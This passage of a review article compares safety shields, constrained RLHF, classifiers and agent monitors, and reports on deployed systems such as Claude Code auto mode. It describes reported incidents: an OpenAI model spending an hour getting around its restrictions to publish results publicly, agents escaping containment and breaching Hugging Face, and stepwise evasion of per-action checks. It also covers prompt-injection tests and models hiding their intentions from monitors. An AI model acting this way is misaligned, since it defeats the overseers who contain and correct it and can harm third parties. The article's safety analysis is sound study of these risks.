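Agents that seldom triggered their safeguard were about equally safe without it, but those that triggered it a hundred times or more per episode broke the speed limit constantly once it was removed. An engineer could therefore treat frequent interventions as a warning sign that an agent depends on its safeguard. This sign is imperfect because a barrier filter can also intervene often with an agent that would seldom break the limit on its own, as the known barrier filter did in three dimensions.

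### Why the penalty often failed

The reward values may explain the dependence. Docking earned 1 point, and each metre of progress towards the target earned 0.0125. The penalty for an intervention was only 0.001 points, while the recipes with penalties deducted at least 0.1 for each step above the speed limit. The penalised agents that triggered the simulating switch 108 times per episode lost about 0.11 points for those interventions, roughly what they earned by moving nine metres closer. They could therefore head for the target too fast and let the safeguard intervene while losing little reward. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of a larger penalty to future work.

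Hamilton and colleagues also found that the random numbers used in training could determine whether an agent became dependent on the safeguard, even when the training setup was otherwise the same. They concluded that training with a safeguard always carries some risk of dependence, though penalties make it less likely.

The fifth recipe was the least successful. The PPO agents trained this way almost never docked, with or without the safeguard, even though they learned from its replacement actions and might have been expected to copy them. Without the safeguard, they also failed at the much simpler task of keeping a pendulum upright for 200 steps. The pendulum fell out of its permitted range after 65 steps on average. They completed every episode when the safeguard was on, but it intervened about 28 times in each. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that the safeguard intervened so much that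 the agents explored too little.

By contrast, the PPO agents that used the other recipes on the pendulum never triggered the safeguard in the final tests and never failed without it. The task was easy enough that they had learned to balance well away from the limit.

### A safeguard that stopped the agent from docking

In three-dimensional docking, the simulating barrier filter (last row of the docking table) did far more harm than good. It intervened at almost every step, and while it was on, agents from every training recipe docked in at most 4% of episodes. Agents trained with a penalty for violations and no safeguard docked in 80% of episodes on their own, but in only 3% with this filter. In the formula for residual risk, the harm from needless interventions outweighed everything else.

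Frequent intervention was not always harmful. In two dimensions, both barrier filters intervened about 135 times per episode with agents of this kind, although without a filter these agents broke the speed limit in only about one step per episode. Almost all of the interventions must have been unnecessary, but the corrections were small, so the docking rate hardly changed.

A safeguard can also fail to enforce its own rule. In three dimensions, unpenalised agents with the simulating switch averaged −33 points with the safeguard on. A crash, 153 interventions and drifting away from the target together account for at most about 3 of those lost points. The rest must come from speeding penalties, which the tests counted for every agent, so the craft must have broken its speed limit many times while the safeguard was meant to enforce it.

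### How far to trust the comparisons

Hamilton and colleagues trained four sets of ten PPO agents on the two-dimensional docking task, with no safeguard and a penalty for violations. Each set was meant for comparison with a different safeguard, but the safeguards played no part in training, so the sets should differ only by chance. Running without a safeguard, they docked in 68%, 69%, 76% and 93% of episodes. Differences of 10 or 20 percentage points between two training methods therefore mean little. Comparisons of the same agents with the safeguard on and off are more reliable, because chance in training affects both results.

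The SAC agents provide weaker evidence because they hardly ever docked under any recipe. Hamilton and colleagues attribute this partly to reward values that other researchers had chosen with PPO in mind. They conclude that dependence on the safeguard was more common with PPO than with SAC, but the SAC docking rate was already so close to zero that removing the safeguard could hardly lower it. The violation counts suggest that some SAC agents did depend on the safeguard. In two dimensions, unpenalised SAC agents with the simulating switch had 46 interventions per episode with the safeguard on and 357 violations with it off.

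Published comparisons may also favour new methods. When Hamilton and colleagues tried to reproduce earlier work on safe reinforcement learning from its original code, they found that some researchers had given their own agents easier starting positions or had tuned only their own method. Once they corrected for this, almost all the reported improvements disappeared. They used ten training runs and recommend averaging over at least five, but *Adaptive Shielding* used three.

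### Comparing the training recipes

The next table averages the PPO docking results over both versions of the task and all four safeguards, except the simulating barrier filter that failed in three dimensions.

| Training recipe | Docked, safeguard on | Docked, safeguard off | Violations per episode, safeguard off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard, no penalty | 50% | 30% | 146 |
| No safeguard, penalty for violations | 80% | 80% | 1.1 |
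| Safeguard, no penalty | 78% | 45% | 138 |
| Safeguard, penalty for interventions | 89% | 81% | 67 |

A safeguard during training did little to make the agent itself safer. Once their safeguard was removed, unpenalised agents broke the speed limit almost as often as agents that had never had one. Penalties made a much larger difference, so Hamilton and colleagues conclude that a well-designed reward matters more than safe exploration. They judge that training without a safeguard and penalising violations is the most effective approach overall. If training itself has to be safe, they recommend a safeguard with a penalty for interventions. They prefer a safeguard that switches to a backup controller at the last moment and uses a safe set defined in advance, because it leaves the agent more freedom to explore.

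Hamilton and colleagues ranked the recipes by how well the agents performed without a safeguard. An engineer who plans to leave the safeguard on might care more about the first column, where training with a safeguard and a penalty for interventions does best, though its lead is smaller than the variation between identical sets of agents. The perfect-filter theorem also supports training and deploying with the same filter, regardless of what the policy would do alone, since under the theorem's assumptions the combination is both safe and as rewarding as possible.

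Two delivery robots can look equally safe while their safeguards work, but the difference between their policies matters once the safeguards can fail. Suppose each safeguard is out of action in one delivery out of 1,000, for reasons unrelated to the danger. If the first robot's policy alone would hit someone once in 10,000 deliveries, that robot will hit someone during an outage about once in 10 million deliveries. If the second robot's policy has learned to rely on the safeguard and would hit someone in one delivery out of ten without it, the rate is about once in 10,000.

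A larger penalty for interventions might remove this dependence, but if the detector is imperfect, it could also teach the policy to avoid setting off alarms instead of avoiding violations. Penalizing actual violations avoids this problem, and the docking agents trained that way were by far the safest when run without a safeguard. They still exceeded the speed limit in about one step per episode, which left some violations for a safeguard to prevent.

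Adding the filter only after training also prevents the policy from learning to depend on it. Kwon and colleagues do this in their work on diabetes. In each group of simulated patients, they train a policy on one patient to recommend insulin doses and meals, and test it on nine others. They add the shield to the trained policy without retraining it, and a model that adapts to the individual patient predicts the blood glucose that would follow each recommendation.

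A policy trained this way has no experience of being overruled, so an intervention may put it in a state it never reached in training, where its next action could be poor. The docking results suggest that this need not be a serious problem. When Hamilton and colleagues added a switching safeguard to agents that had trained without one but with a penalty for violations, the docking rate changed by less than two percentage points in all four cases. However, the same kind of agent almost stopped docking with the faulty barrier filter, so engineers still have to test each policy with the filter they intend to use.

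## Experiments on language models

A language model writes its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is the policy, the user's prompt is the starting state, each token is an action, and a finished answer is an episode. Developers use reinforcement learning to make good answers more likely. They can also put separate safeguards around the trained model. These are usually *classifiers*, which label prompts and answers as harmful or harmless, and checkers that inspect *tool calls*, the commands a model uses to run code, send an email or move money.

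### A limit on the average over prompts

In ordinary *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to write answers that score well. A single score has to cover both helpfulness and harm. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated the two. Workers ranked answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The researchers used these data to train a reward model R and a cost model C.

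The cost model assigns a positive cost C to answers it classes as harmful and a negative cost to the rest. It estimates the probability that an answer is harmful as 1/(1 + e^(−C)), so a cost of 0 means 50%, a cost of 5 means 99.3%, and a cost of −10 means about 0.005%.

Dai and colleagues wanted a limit on every answer:

maximise E[R] subject to C ≤ 0 for every prompt and every answer.

They considered this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they replaced it with a limit on the average over prompts and answers:

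maximise E[R] subject to E[C] + d ≤ 0.

Here d is a number the designer sets to make the limit stricter or looser, not the cost budget of earlier sections. The model was trained with the Lagrangian method.

For robots, a limit on average cost at least restricted how many episodes could be very bad, because no episode had a negative cost. Here costs can be negative, so that restriction disappears. If a model gives harmful answers, each with a cost of 1, to 99% of prompts and extremely safe answers, each with a cost of −99, to the remaining 1%, its average cost is zero.

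Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, give an example with two prompts. The answer to the first has a cost of −10 and the answer to the second a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero on average cost although its second answer is harmful. They call this *safety compensation*. The cost scale makes the problem worse, because lowering the first answer's cost from −5 to −10 reduces its estimated probability of harm by less than one percentage point but fully offsets the second answer's cost.

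Safe RLHF still greatly reduced harmful answers. Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small model, in three rounds, adding prompts that researchers had found to cause trouble. According to human labels, the share of harmful answers to their evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The final model, Beaver-v3, was also more helpful. Many of the evaluation prompts deliberately covered dangerous subjects, so 2.45% is not an estimate for everyday use. Dai and colleagues wrote that checks were also warranted before and after the model answers.

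### Penalising each harmful answer

In RePO, Peng and colleagues replaced the cost C in the penalty with max(C, 0), so every safe answer counts as zero and cannot offset a harmful one. In their two-prompt example, the average becomes 2.5 instead of −2.5, and the penalty rises where Safe RLHF would have lowered it. Strong regret applies the same max operation to whole policies. During training, RePO improves only the helpfulness of safe answers and applies the penalty to harmful ones.

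The experiments compared RePO with Safe RLHF on two small models. The cost model that guided RePO's training also scored the answers in the middle columns. GPT-4 judged answers to a different set of prompts, with only slight overlap, so its column should not be compared with the one beside it.

| Model | Average cost | Harmful, by cost model | Harmful, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 6.24 | 56.0% | 76.3% |
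| Alpaca-7B with Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 9.4% | 48.8% |
| Alpaca-7B with RePO | −13.85 | 3.9% | 28.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 7.51 | 58.4% | 78.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B with Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 23.3% | 54.1% |
| Llama3.2-3B with RePO | −12.43 | 8.5% | 31.4% |

Both Safe RLHF models had an average cost far below the limit of zero, yet the cost model classed 9% of one model's answers and 23% of the other's as harmful. In another experiment, Peng and colleagues started with a model whose average cost was already below zero, although nearly half its answers were unsafe. More training under the average limit did not make it safer, but RePO reduced the number of unsafe answers.

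RePO did not make every answer safe either. Peng and colleagues prove that their formulation is equivalent to a limit on every answer, but only if the penalty can grow without bound. In practice they cap it, so the reward for a sufficiently helpful answer can outweigh the penalty, as it can with the finite penalty in Sauté.

### More confidence in the same average

An average measured on a limited number of answers may also differ from the true one. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a test for this. They divide the prompts into two sets, train the model on the first under a deliberately strict limit, and use the second to calculate an upper bound on the average cost:

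average + t × s/√m,

where s is the standard deviation of the costs, m is the number of answers tested, and t is about 1.65 for 95% confidence in a large test. If the bound is within the limit, the method returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to an earlier model.

Suppose the limit is zero and 1,000 test answers have an average cost of −0.3 with a standard deviation of 5. The bound is −0.04, so the model passes. With only 100 answers, the bound would be 0.53 and the same model would fail, which is sensible protection against small samples. But the developer can be highly confident in the average even when many individual answers are harmful. If the costs follow a bell curve, about 48% of the passing model's answers are harmful, with a cost above zero.

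Chittepu and colleagues train their cost model only on comparisons between answers, without the safe and unsafe labels that Dai and colleagues used. Comparisons determine the differences between costs but not their level, since adding 3 to every cost leaves all the comparisons unchanged. A cost of zero therefore does not by itself separate harmful answers from harmless ones, so the developer has to choose the limit with care.

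*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) keeps the limit on average cost but tries to reduce the computing resources needed for training, since Safe RLHF has to train three large models. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes RAD, a method also from Chittepu and others, which constrains the distribution of costs instead of the average. Such a constraint usually requires the new model to exceed any given cost no more often than a reference does. This controls the tail as well as the average, but only relative to the reference.

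All these methods change the model's weights. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that the kind of test Chittepu and colleagues use can certify a model produced by the same procedure, but cannot regulate one that somebody else has already trained. To regulate such a model, a developer has to intervene while it is answering.

### A safety budget for a single answer

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, adapted Sauté to language models. Their system, InferenceGuard, leaves the model unchanged and gives each answer a cost budget of 10. As the model writes, InferenceGuard subtracts the cost so far and keeps track of the balance:

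1. The model writes 128 possible continuations, each 32 tokens long.
2. A scoring rule gives a large penalty to any continuation that has used up the budget. In one version, a small extra network also predicts whether the finished answer will stay within budget.
3. InferenceGuard keeps the best quarter of the continuations, and the model extends them.
4. If none is safe, the model tries again, and InferenceGuard prevents it from repeating the tokens that failed.

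The theorem behind this concerns the almost-sure constraint, under which an answer has zero probability of going over budget. If the problem with an infinite penalty has an optimal policy with a finite expected cost, that policy meets the constraint. The theorem assumes that such a policy exists and that the search finds it. It also assumes that no cost is negative, so that an answer's accumulated cost can't fall. Many of the average costs in the experiments are below zero, so the cost model's raw scores violate this assumption.

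Ji, Ramesh and colleagues tested InferenceGuard on Alpaca-7B and on Beaver-v3, the model that Safe RLHF produced from Alpaca-7B. Their experiments therefore test constrained training and the runtime safeguard both separately and together. The table gives the share of answers that exceeded the budget, using the version of InferenceGuard with the extra network.

| | Without InferenceGuard | With InferenceGuard |
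|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B (no constrained training) | 70.5% | 9.0% |
| Beaver-v3 (constrained training) | 24.1% | 0% |

Constrained training and the runtime safeguard each left many violations when used alone, but together they left none in this test. The safeguard was also more effective with the improved policy. It cut the rate of over-budget answers to about 13% of its original level with Alpaca-7B, and to zero with Beaver-v3. In the simulated city, by contrast, the emergency brake prevented a smaller share of crashes once the driver had improved.

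A likely reason is that InferenceGuard can only choose among answers the model generates. If all 128 of Alpaca-7B's continuations are harmful, InferenceGuard has no safe one to select, whereas Beaver-v3 will usually generate several safe ones. A designer could add a fixed refusal as a fallback, which is simpler than any backup available to a drone in a gust of wind.

The results again show that average cost is a poor measure of how often answers stay within budget. One alternative generated 500 answers with Alpaca-7B and picked the one with the best combination of reward and cost. Its average cost was −1.27, but only 52% of its answers were within budget. When the selection used the remaining budget instead, the average cost rose to 0.42, but the share of answers within budget also rose, to 66%. The first method had a lower average because it further reduced the cost of answers that were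 already safe.

The 0% figure calls for some caution because the same cost model guided the search and scored the results, so any harm it failed to detect would have counted as safe. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues did not test users who deliberately try to get round the safeguard, and they leave this to future work. The search also raised the average time per answer from 1.2 to 39 seconds with Beaver-v3 and from 1.1 to 71 seconds with Alpaca-7B.

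### Classifiers around the model

A classifier can require much less computation than a search because it only has to judge text, not find a better answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, describes classifiers trained on artificial examples of permitted and forbidden content. The researchers tested them on 10,000 artificial prompts designed to obtain harmful answers. The classifiers reduced the share of successful attempts from 86% to 4.4%, so they missed about one in twenty of the attempts that would otherwise have worked. They also increased refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%.

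Anthropic's successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), applies a lightweight check to every exchange and a more compute-intensive one only to those the first check flags as suspicious. The system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic and used a fortieth of the computation of a single classifier that examined every exchange in full.

As with the robot's false alarms, most refusals can still be mistaken when harmful requests are rare. If 100 requests in a million are harmful and a system refuses 0.05% of all requests, it refuses 500, and at least 400 of those requests are harmless. But a mistaken refusal is usually a minor inconvenience for the user.

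### Checks on agents that use tools

When a language model can use tools, a violation may be an irreversible action, such as a payment. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safety for such agents. They consider runtime monitoring the most mature means of enforcement. In one study, it reduced a household agent's unsafe actions by 65.37%, although its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences.

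However, blocking an unsafe action does not complete the task. In another study in the review, agents carried out transactions for users under a safeguard that stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings they completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe routes when blocked. A miss rate per action can therefore be misleading. If an agent makes ten separate unsafe attempts and the safeguard has a 94% chance of stopping each one, the chance that at least one succeeds is 46%.

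Dantas and colleagues say this single study needs independent replication. They rate the evidence for seven of the review's nine main claims as very low certainty because each claim rests on one or two studies in narrow fields. The finding still points to a better measure, the *safe success rate*, which is the share of tasks an agent completes correctly without breaking a safety rule. An agent scores zero if it does nothing or if it completes every task dangerously.

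Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used this measure in *HARDE* to tune a safeguard with three parts. One selects which proposed actions need checking, a second model assesses their risk, and a third part provides instructions for the agent to continue safely. Some tests combined benign tasks with attacks, such as misleading tool output. On the AgentDyn benchmark, agents without any safeguard completed 92.5% of tasks and resisted 86.9% of attacks, with a safe success rate of 81.6%. On Agent-SafetyBench, the safe success rate was 62.7%.

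The safeguard's design affected how many tasks the agent completed. When another language model, GPT-5.4, designed a safeguard for AgentDyn in a single attempt, task completion fell to 58.2%. With the safeguard HARDE produced through repeated testing and revision, task completion was 93.7%. Liu and colleagues report that HARDE also improved safety. But what HARDE learned with one monitoring model worked less well with another, so a developer who replaces the monitor may have to tune the whole safeguard again.

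A safeguard can also act after an incident. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a system of the same name that checks each completed step against rules in plain English, such as one that forbids copying a sensitive file into an unprotected directory. If the agent has broken a rule, AIR instructs it to repair the damage and stop the task, then writes a new rule to block similar plans in future. Xiao and colleagues report that AIR detected more than 90% of incidents and repaired more than 95% across agents that write code, operate computers, and act in physical or simulated surroundings. If the second figure covers only detected incidents, AIR repaired at least about 86% of all incidents. This approach works much better for a copied file, which the agent can delete, than for a payment or a leaked password.

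### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

If all 1,000 answers in a test are harmless, the true rate of harm is probably below 0.3%, by the rule of three. A company whose model answers millions of questions a day needs to know about much rarer failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that the model would give the harmful answer to each test prompt, which is more informative than recording a pass or a fail. When the harmful answer is an exact piece of text, they can calculate this probability from the model's token probabilities, even if the text never appears in any test.

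They then look at the prompts with the highest probabilities, p. Each prompt gets a score of −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as that score rises. Extending the line gives a forecast for the worst prompt in a much larger set.

If the riskiest of 1,000 test prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, its −ln p is 13.8. If the line's slope is −5, −ln p for the riskiest of a million prompts, a thousand times as many, should be smaller by a factor of 1,000^(1/5), or about 4. That makes it about 3.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 3%. The pattern among 1,000 test prompts that all looked safe therefore implies that the larger set contains an unsafe one.

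Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could work across up to three orders of magnitude, for example from 1,000 prompts to a million. The forecasts assume that the trend stays linear beyond the data and that users' prompts resemble the test prompts. A new product or a new group of users can suddenly make the second assumption false.

### Where the comparison with robots fails

No boundary for harmful text is as clear as a measurable limit, such as keeping a robot at least half a metre from a person. The workers who labelled answers for Dai and colleagues agreed on safety only 66.5% of the time, and the final cost model's classifications matched their labels for 85.8% of answers. The perfect-filter theorem starts from a known safe set, so it is of little help where people disagree about which answers belong in that set. Rules for tools can be more exact, such as a limit on the size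 of a payment, but somebody has to write them. On one benchmark in the review by Dantas and colleagues, language models translated plain instructions into a formal planning language with the correct meaning only 24.8% to 34.2% of the time.

A safeguard for text is often another language model trained on similar data, so it may fail on the same cases as the policy, much as the students' programs shared mistakes. AIR is an extreme case, because the agent's own model decides whether the agent has caused an incident. An agent that fails to recognize a sensitive file is likely to miss the problem both when it copies the file and when it checks the result. A rule outside the model avoids this weakness for requirements that a simple program can verify, such as which folders an agent may write to.

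A delivery robot's failure rate on ordinary streets is a fair guide to its danger because most people don't try to make it hit them. Some users of a language model, however, search for the rare prompt that produces a harmful answer. If one prompt in a million does so, a random test of 1,000 prompts will almost certainly miss it. A user who finds it can use it repeatedly and share it with others, and the one-in-a-million rate then no longer describes the risk.

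## Records from deployed systems

Companies that run live systems seldom switch off each layer and count what happens, as researchers can in an experiment. Most public records come from these companies, which choose what to count. None of the accounts below gives a cost budget, so they test only a broader form of the two-layer argument, in which the first layer is any kind of safety training or built-in limit.

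### A cooling plant and a fighter aircraft

In 2018, Google let a learned controller run the cooling in some of its data centres. An earlier version had only advised the operators. Every five minutes, neural networks predicted how different settings would affect energy use, and the controller picked the settings with the lowest predicted use among those that met the operators' safety limits. The local control system then checked these settings against its own limits before carrying them out. Operators could take back control at any time. They also confined the controller to a narrower range than the plant allowed, giving up some savings for reliability.

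Gamble and Gao, of Google and DeepMind, described this arrangement in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018). They reported average energy savings of about 30%, but not how many settings the local system rejected or how often operators stepped in, so readers cannot calculate a miss rate. A later paper, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), reports savings of about 9% and 13% in live experiments at two other facilities, and lists staying within constraints among the main difficulties.

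The X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test flight software. DARPA, the US defence research agency, began flying learned policies on it in December 2022, and in September 2023 the policies flew practice dogfights against a human pilot in another F-16. The X-62A had built-in flight limits, and safety pilots on board could switch the software off. DARPA and the Air Force announced in 2024 that the safety pilots never had to do so during the dogfights.

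They reported 21 test flights in all. Even if none had needed an intervention, the true intervention rate could plausibly be as high as one flight in seven, by the rule of three. The engineers also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the programme, so the flights did not test a single fixed policy.

### Claude Code: a classifier in place of a person

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. It originally asked for permission before most actions that could change anything. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026), users approve 97% of these requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off. These figures suggest that ISO's warning that people may defeat a safeguard also applies to software.

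*Auto mode*, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, replaces most of these requests with a classifier. Reading files and editing files inside the user's project need no check. For most other actions, the classifier, a language model, reads the user's messages and the agent's commands and makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking. If it would block the action, it reasons through the case and may let the action proceed. A blocked agent has to look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

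The classifier does not receive the agent's explanations, because they could lead it to a bad decision. It also does not receive the output of the agent's tools, because an attacker could hide instructions there. The classifier was worse at catching dangerous actions when its input included both.

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions:

| | False alarms in 10,000 ordinary actions | Missed among 52 real dangerous actions | Missed among 1,000 artificial data leaks |
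|---|---|---|---|
| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| With the second look | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second look removes about 95% of the false alarms but causes most of the misses, because it releases about a tenth of the real dangerous actions after the quick decision has stopped them.

Of the violations, the 52 real actions matter most for the two-layer argument because a trained model attempted them in ordinary work. The classifier missed them three times as often as the artificial ones. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks for a tidy-up has not necessarily agreed to an irreversible deletion. The agent had made the same kind of mistake when it proposed the action, so the two layers tended to fail on the same ambiguous requests.

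With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they exclude dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions the 52 cases were drawn from, so readers can't calculate the residual risk per session.

### Comparing the classifier with human reviewers

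In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for several subscription plans, based partly on a study of 1,053 paid testers. Each tester saw one permission request for a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89%. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

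Anthropic also reports that the testers blocked only six commands that the classifier allowed. That is about 5% of the 116 commands the classifier missed, whereas the testers caught 137 of the other 937, or about 15%. The testers and the classifier therefore did not fail independently, and a human reviewer placed behind the classifier would have caught even fewer of its misses than the reviewer's overall catch rate suggests.

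The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than professionals working on a live system. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

Evidence from real use is harder to interpret. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and may have chosen differently for risky work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they are not rates for ordinary use.

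Anthropic describes three dangerous actions that auto mode blocked inside the company. In one, the agent tried to publish an internal report on a public site after an upload had failed. In another, it tried to delete training jobs that occupied hundreds of processors. These examples show that a trained model still attempts serious violations and that the safeguard stops some of them, but they do not show how many it stops.

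Anthropic also treats the number of blocks at one customer, Gusto, as evidence that the classifier is useful. About 10% of Gusto's sessions contain at least one block. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action and independent errors, about 10% of sessions with 26 checked actions would contain a block even if the agent never attempted anything dangerous.

### Deliberate attacks on coding agents

Two outside firms tested auto mode against attacks. Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions, and Anthropic used some of the results to improve the classifier. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% over all the attacks, including those Anthropic had seen. Among the attacks Anthropic had not seen, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

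Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, tested hidden instructions that try to turn an agent against its user. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each on agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, with and without automatic checks on their actions:

| | Attacks that succeeded without checks | Attacks that succeeded with checks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's latest models in Claude Code | 0.09% | 0% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

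Anthropic tested three models with auto mode. If the unchecked figure covers the same three, it means about two of 2,160 attacks succeeded, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. Its record of zero successful attacks is therefore weak evidence about the classifier. That result also comes from only 72 different scenarios, and repeating each one reveals little about new kinds of attack. OpenAI had since released a newer version of its check, which might have done better.

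Codex's check prevented about 69% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but more than one attack in 20 still succeeded.

Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a less favourable result from a test with 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, in which auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions. Many of these actions were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without running the classifier. The ambiguity makes 81% a poor estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use, but the file edits reveal a gap in coverage that a more accurate classifier would not close.

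More users now depend on these figures because, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a later release made auto mode the starting mode on every plan.

### OpenAI's long-running model

In July 2026, OpenAI reported on a model it had trained to work on a problem for very long periods and had made available to some employees. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model acted against instructions in ways that tests before its release had not revealed. On one occasion, it was supposed to post results only in a company chat channel, but it spent about an hour getting past its restrictions and then published them on a public site. Earlier models had given up when they met such restrictions.

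On another occasion, the model worked towards a forbidden result through steps that could each look acceptable. A safeguard that checks one action at a time can miss such a sequence, just as a probabilistic shield can allow two actions whose combined risk exceeds the limit.

OpenAI paused access, trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, and added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session for the user to review. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the missed ones low-severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

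OpenAI does not report how many situations were replayed or how many actions were caught or missed, and it does not separate the effect of the new training from that of the monitor. The severity ratings may also understate the risk. One missed action was a command to stop every process the model was allowed to stop on one machine, which had no effect because it timed out. A rating based on that outcome would not account for the harm the command could have done.

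### After the summer's incidents

That July, OpenAI agents in a research environment escaped their containment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Neither their training nor the containment stopped the agents from going far beyond their task.

Incomplete monitoring was again part of the explanation. OpenAI had concentrated on the training runs and internal uses it considered most dangerous, and did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI reported extending monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for its more capable models. It estimated that this monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

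The new system mostly detects violations instead of preventing them. OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of finding worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then had another 30 minutes to establish a false alarm, and otherwise had to pause the activity. An agent could therefore continue for up to an hour after the system detected a problem. That is too slow to stop a robot from hitting someone, but it can be fast enough to interrupt an attack that takes days.

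When OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the July incident, its new monitoring system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But the engineers already knew about this incident when they built the system, so the replay is weak evidence of how the system would handle an unfamiliar one.

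In September, a model in training reached the internet without permission. Containment had failed again, but this time the monitoring system flagged the incident within 15 minutes, and a person began examining the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. This is a single case, and such a report would not include incidents that the monitor missed.

OpenAI has a way to look for missed incidents. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes lightweight detectors that inspect a model's internal activity. A second model reviews whatever they flag, along with a random 5% of what they don't flag, and the most suspicious cases go to an investigating agent. If the review finds ten violations in the random sample, the detectors have probably missed about 200. This estimate is too low if the reviewer misses the same cases as the detectors. For the riskiest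 training runs and for internal use of its coding agent, OpenAI skips the detectors and sends everything to the reviewer. The article gives no violation counts from the sample.

In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* announced stronger containment. OpenAI's strongest models attacked this containment and found further weaknesses, including ways for supposedly isolated tasks to communicate. OpenAI resumed frontier training with stronger defences.

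By November, OpenAI had concluded that it should not rely on containment alone. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI relies mostly on containment and monitoring during training, when nobody yet knows how well the model will behave, and it cuts frontier training off from the live internet. As more people gain access to the model, the model's own behaviour and the controls on the system around it become more important.

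### Safety cases for training runs

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace the practice to safety-critical industries and discuss how to adapt it to advanced AI.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an aspiration, and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult. The guidelines cover training, containment and monitoring, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* explains:

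- In training, developers should avoid rewarding a model for exploiting flaws in its tasks, and should penalise attempts to do so. They should also track whether it recognises that it is being tested.
- For containment, they should have partly trained models attack the environment, and fix the weaknesses these models find.
- For monitoring, they should watch for misaligned actions as they happen, be able to pause a run automatically, and keep records that an agent cannot alter.

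The guidelines recommend that automated graders not see a model's written reasoning, because training on it can interfere with runtime monitoring. Many monitors read this reasoning for signs that the model intends to break a rule. OpenAI uses the term *monitorability* for how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. If the program that assigns rewards also reads the reasoning, the model can learn to hide its intentions, much as a robot's policy can learn to avoid alarms.

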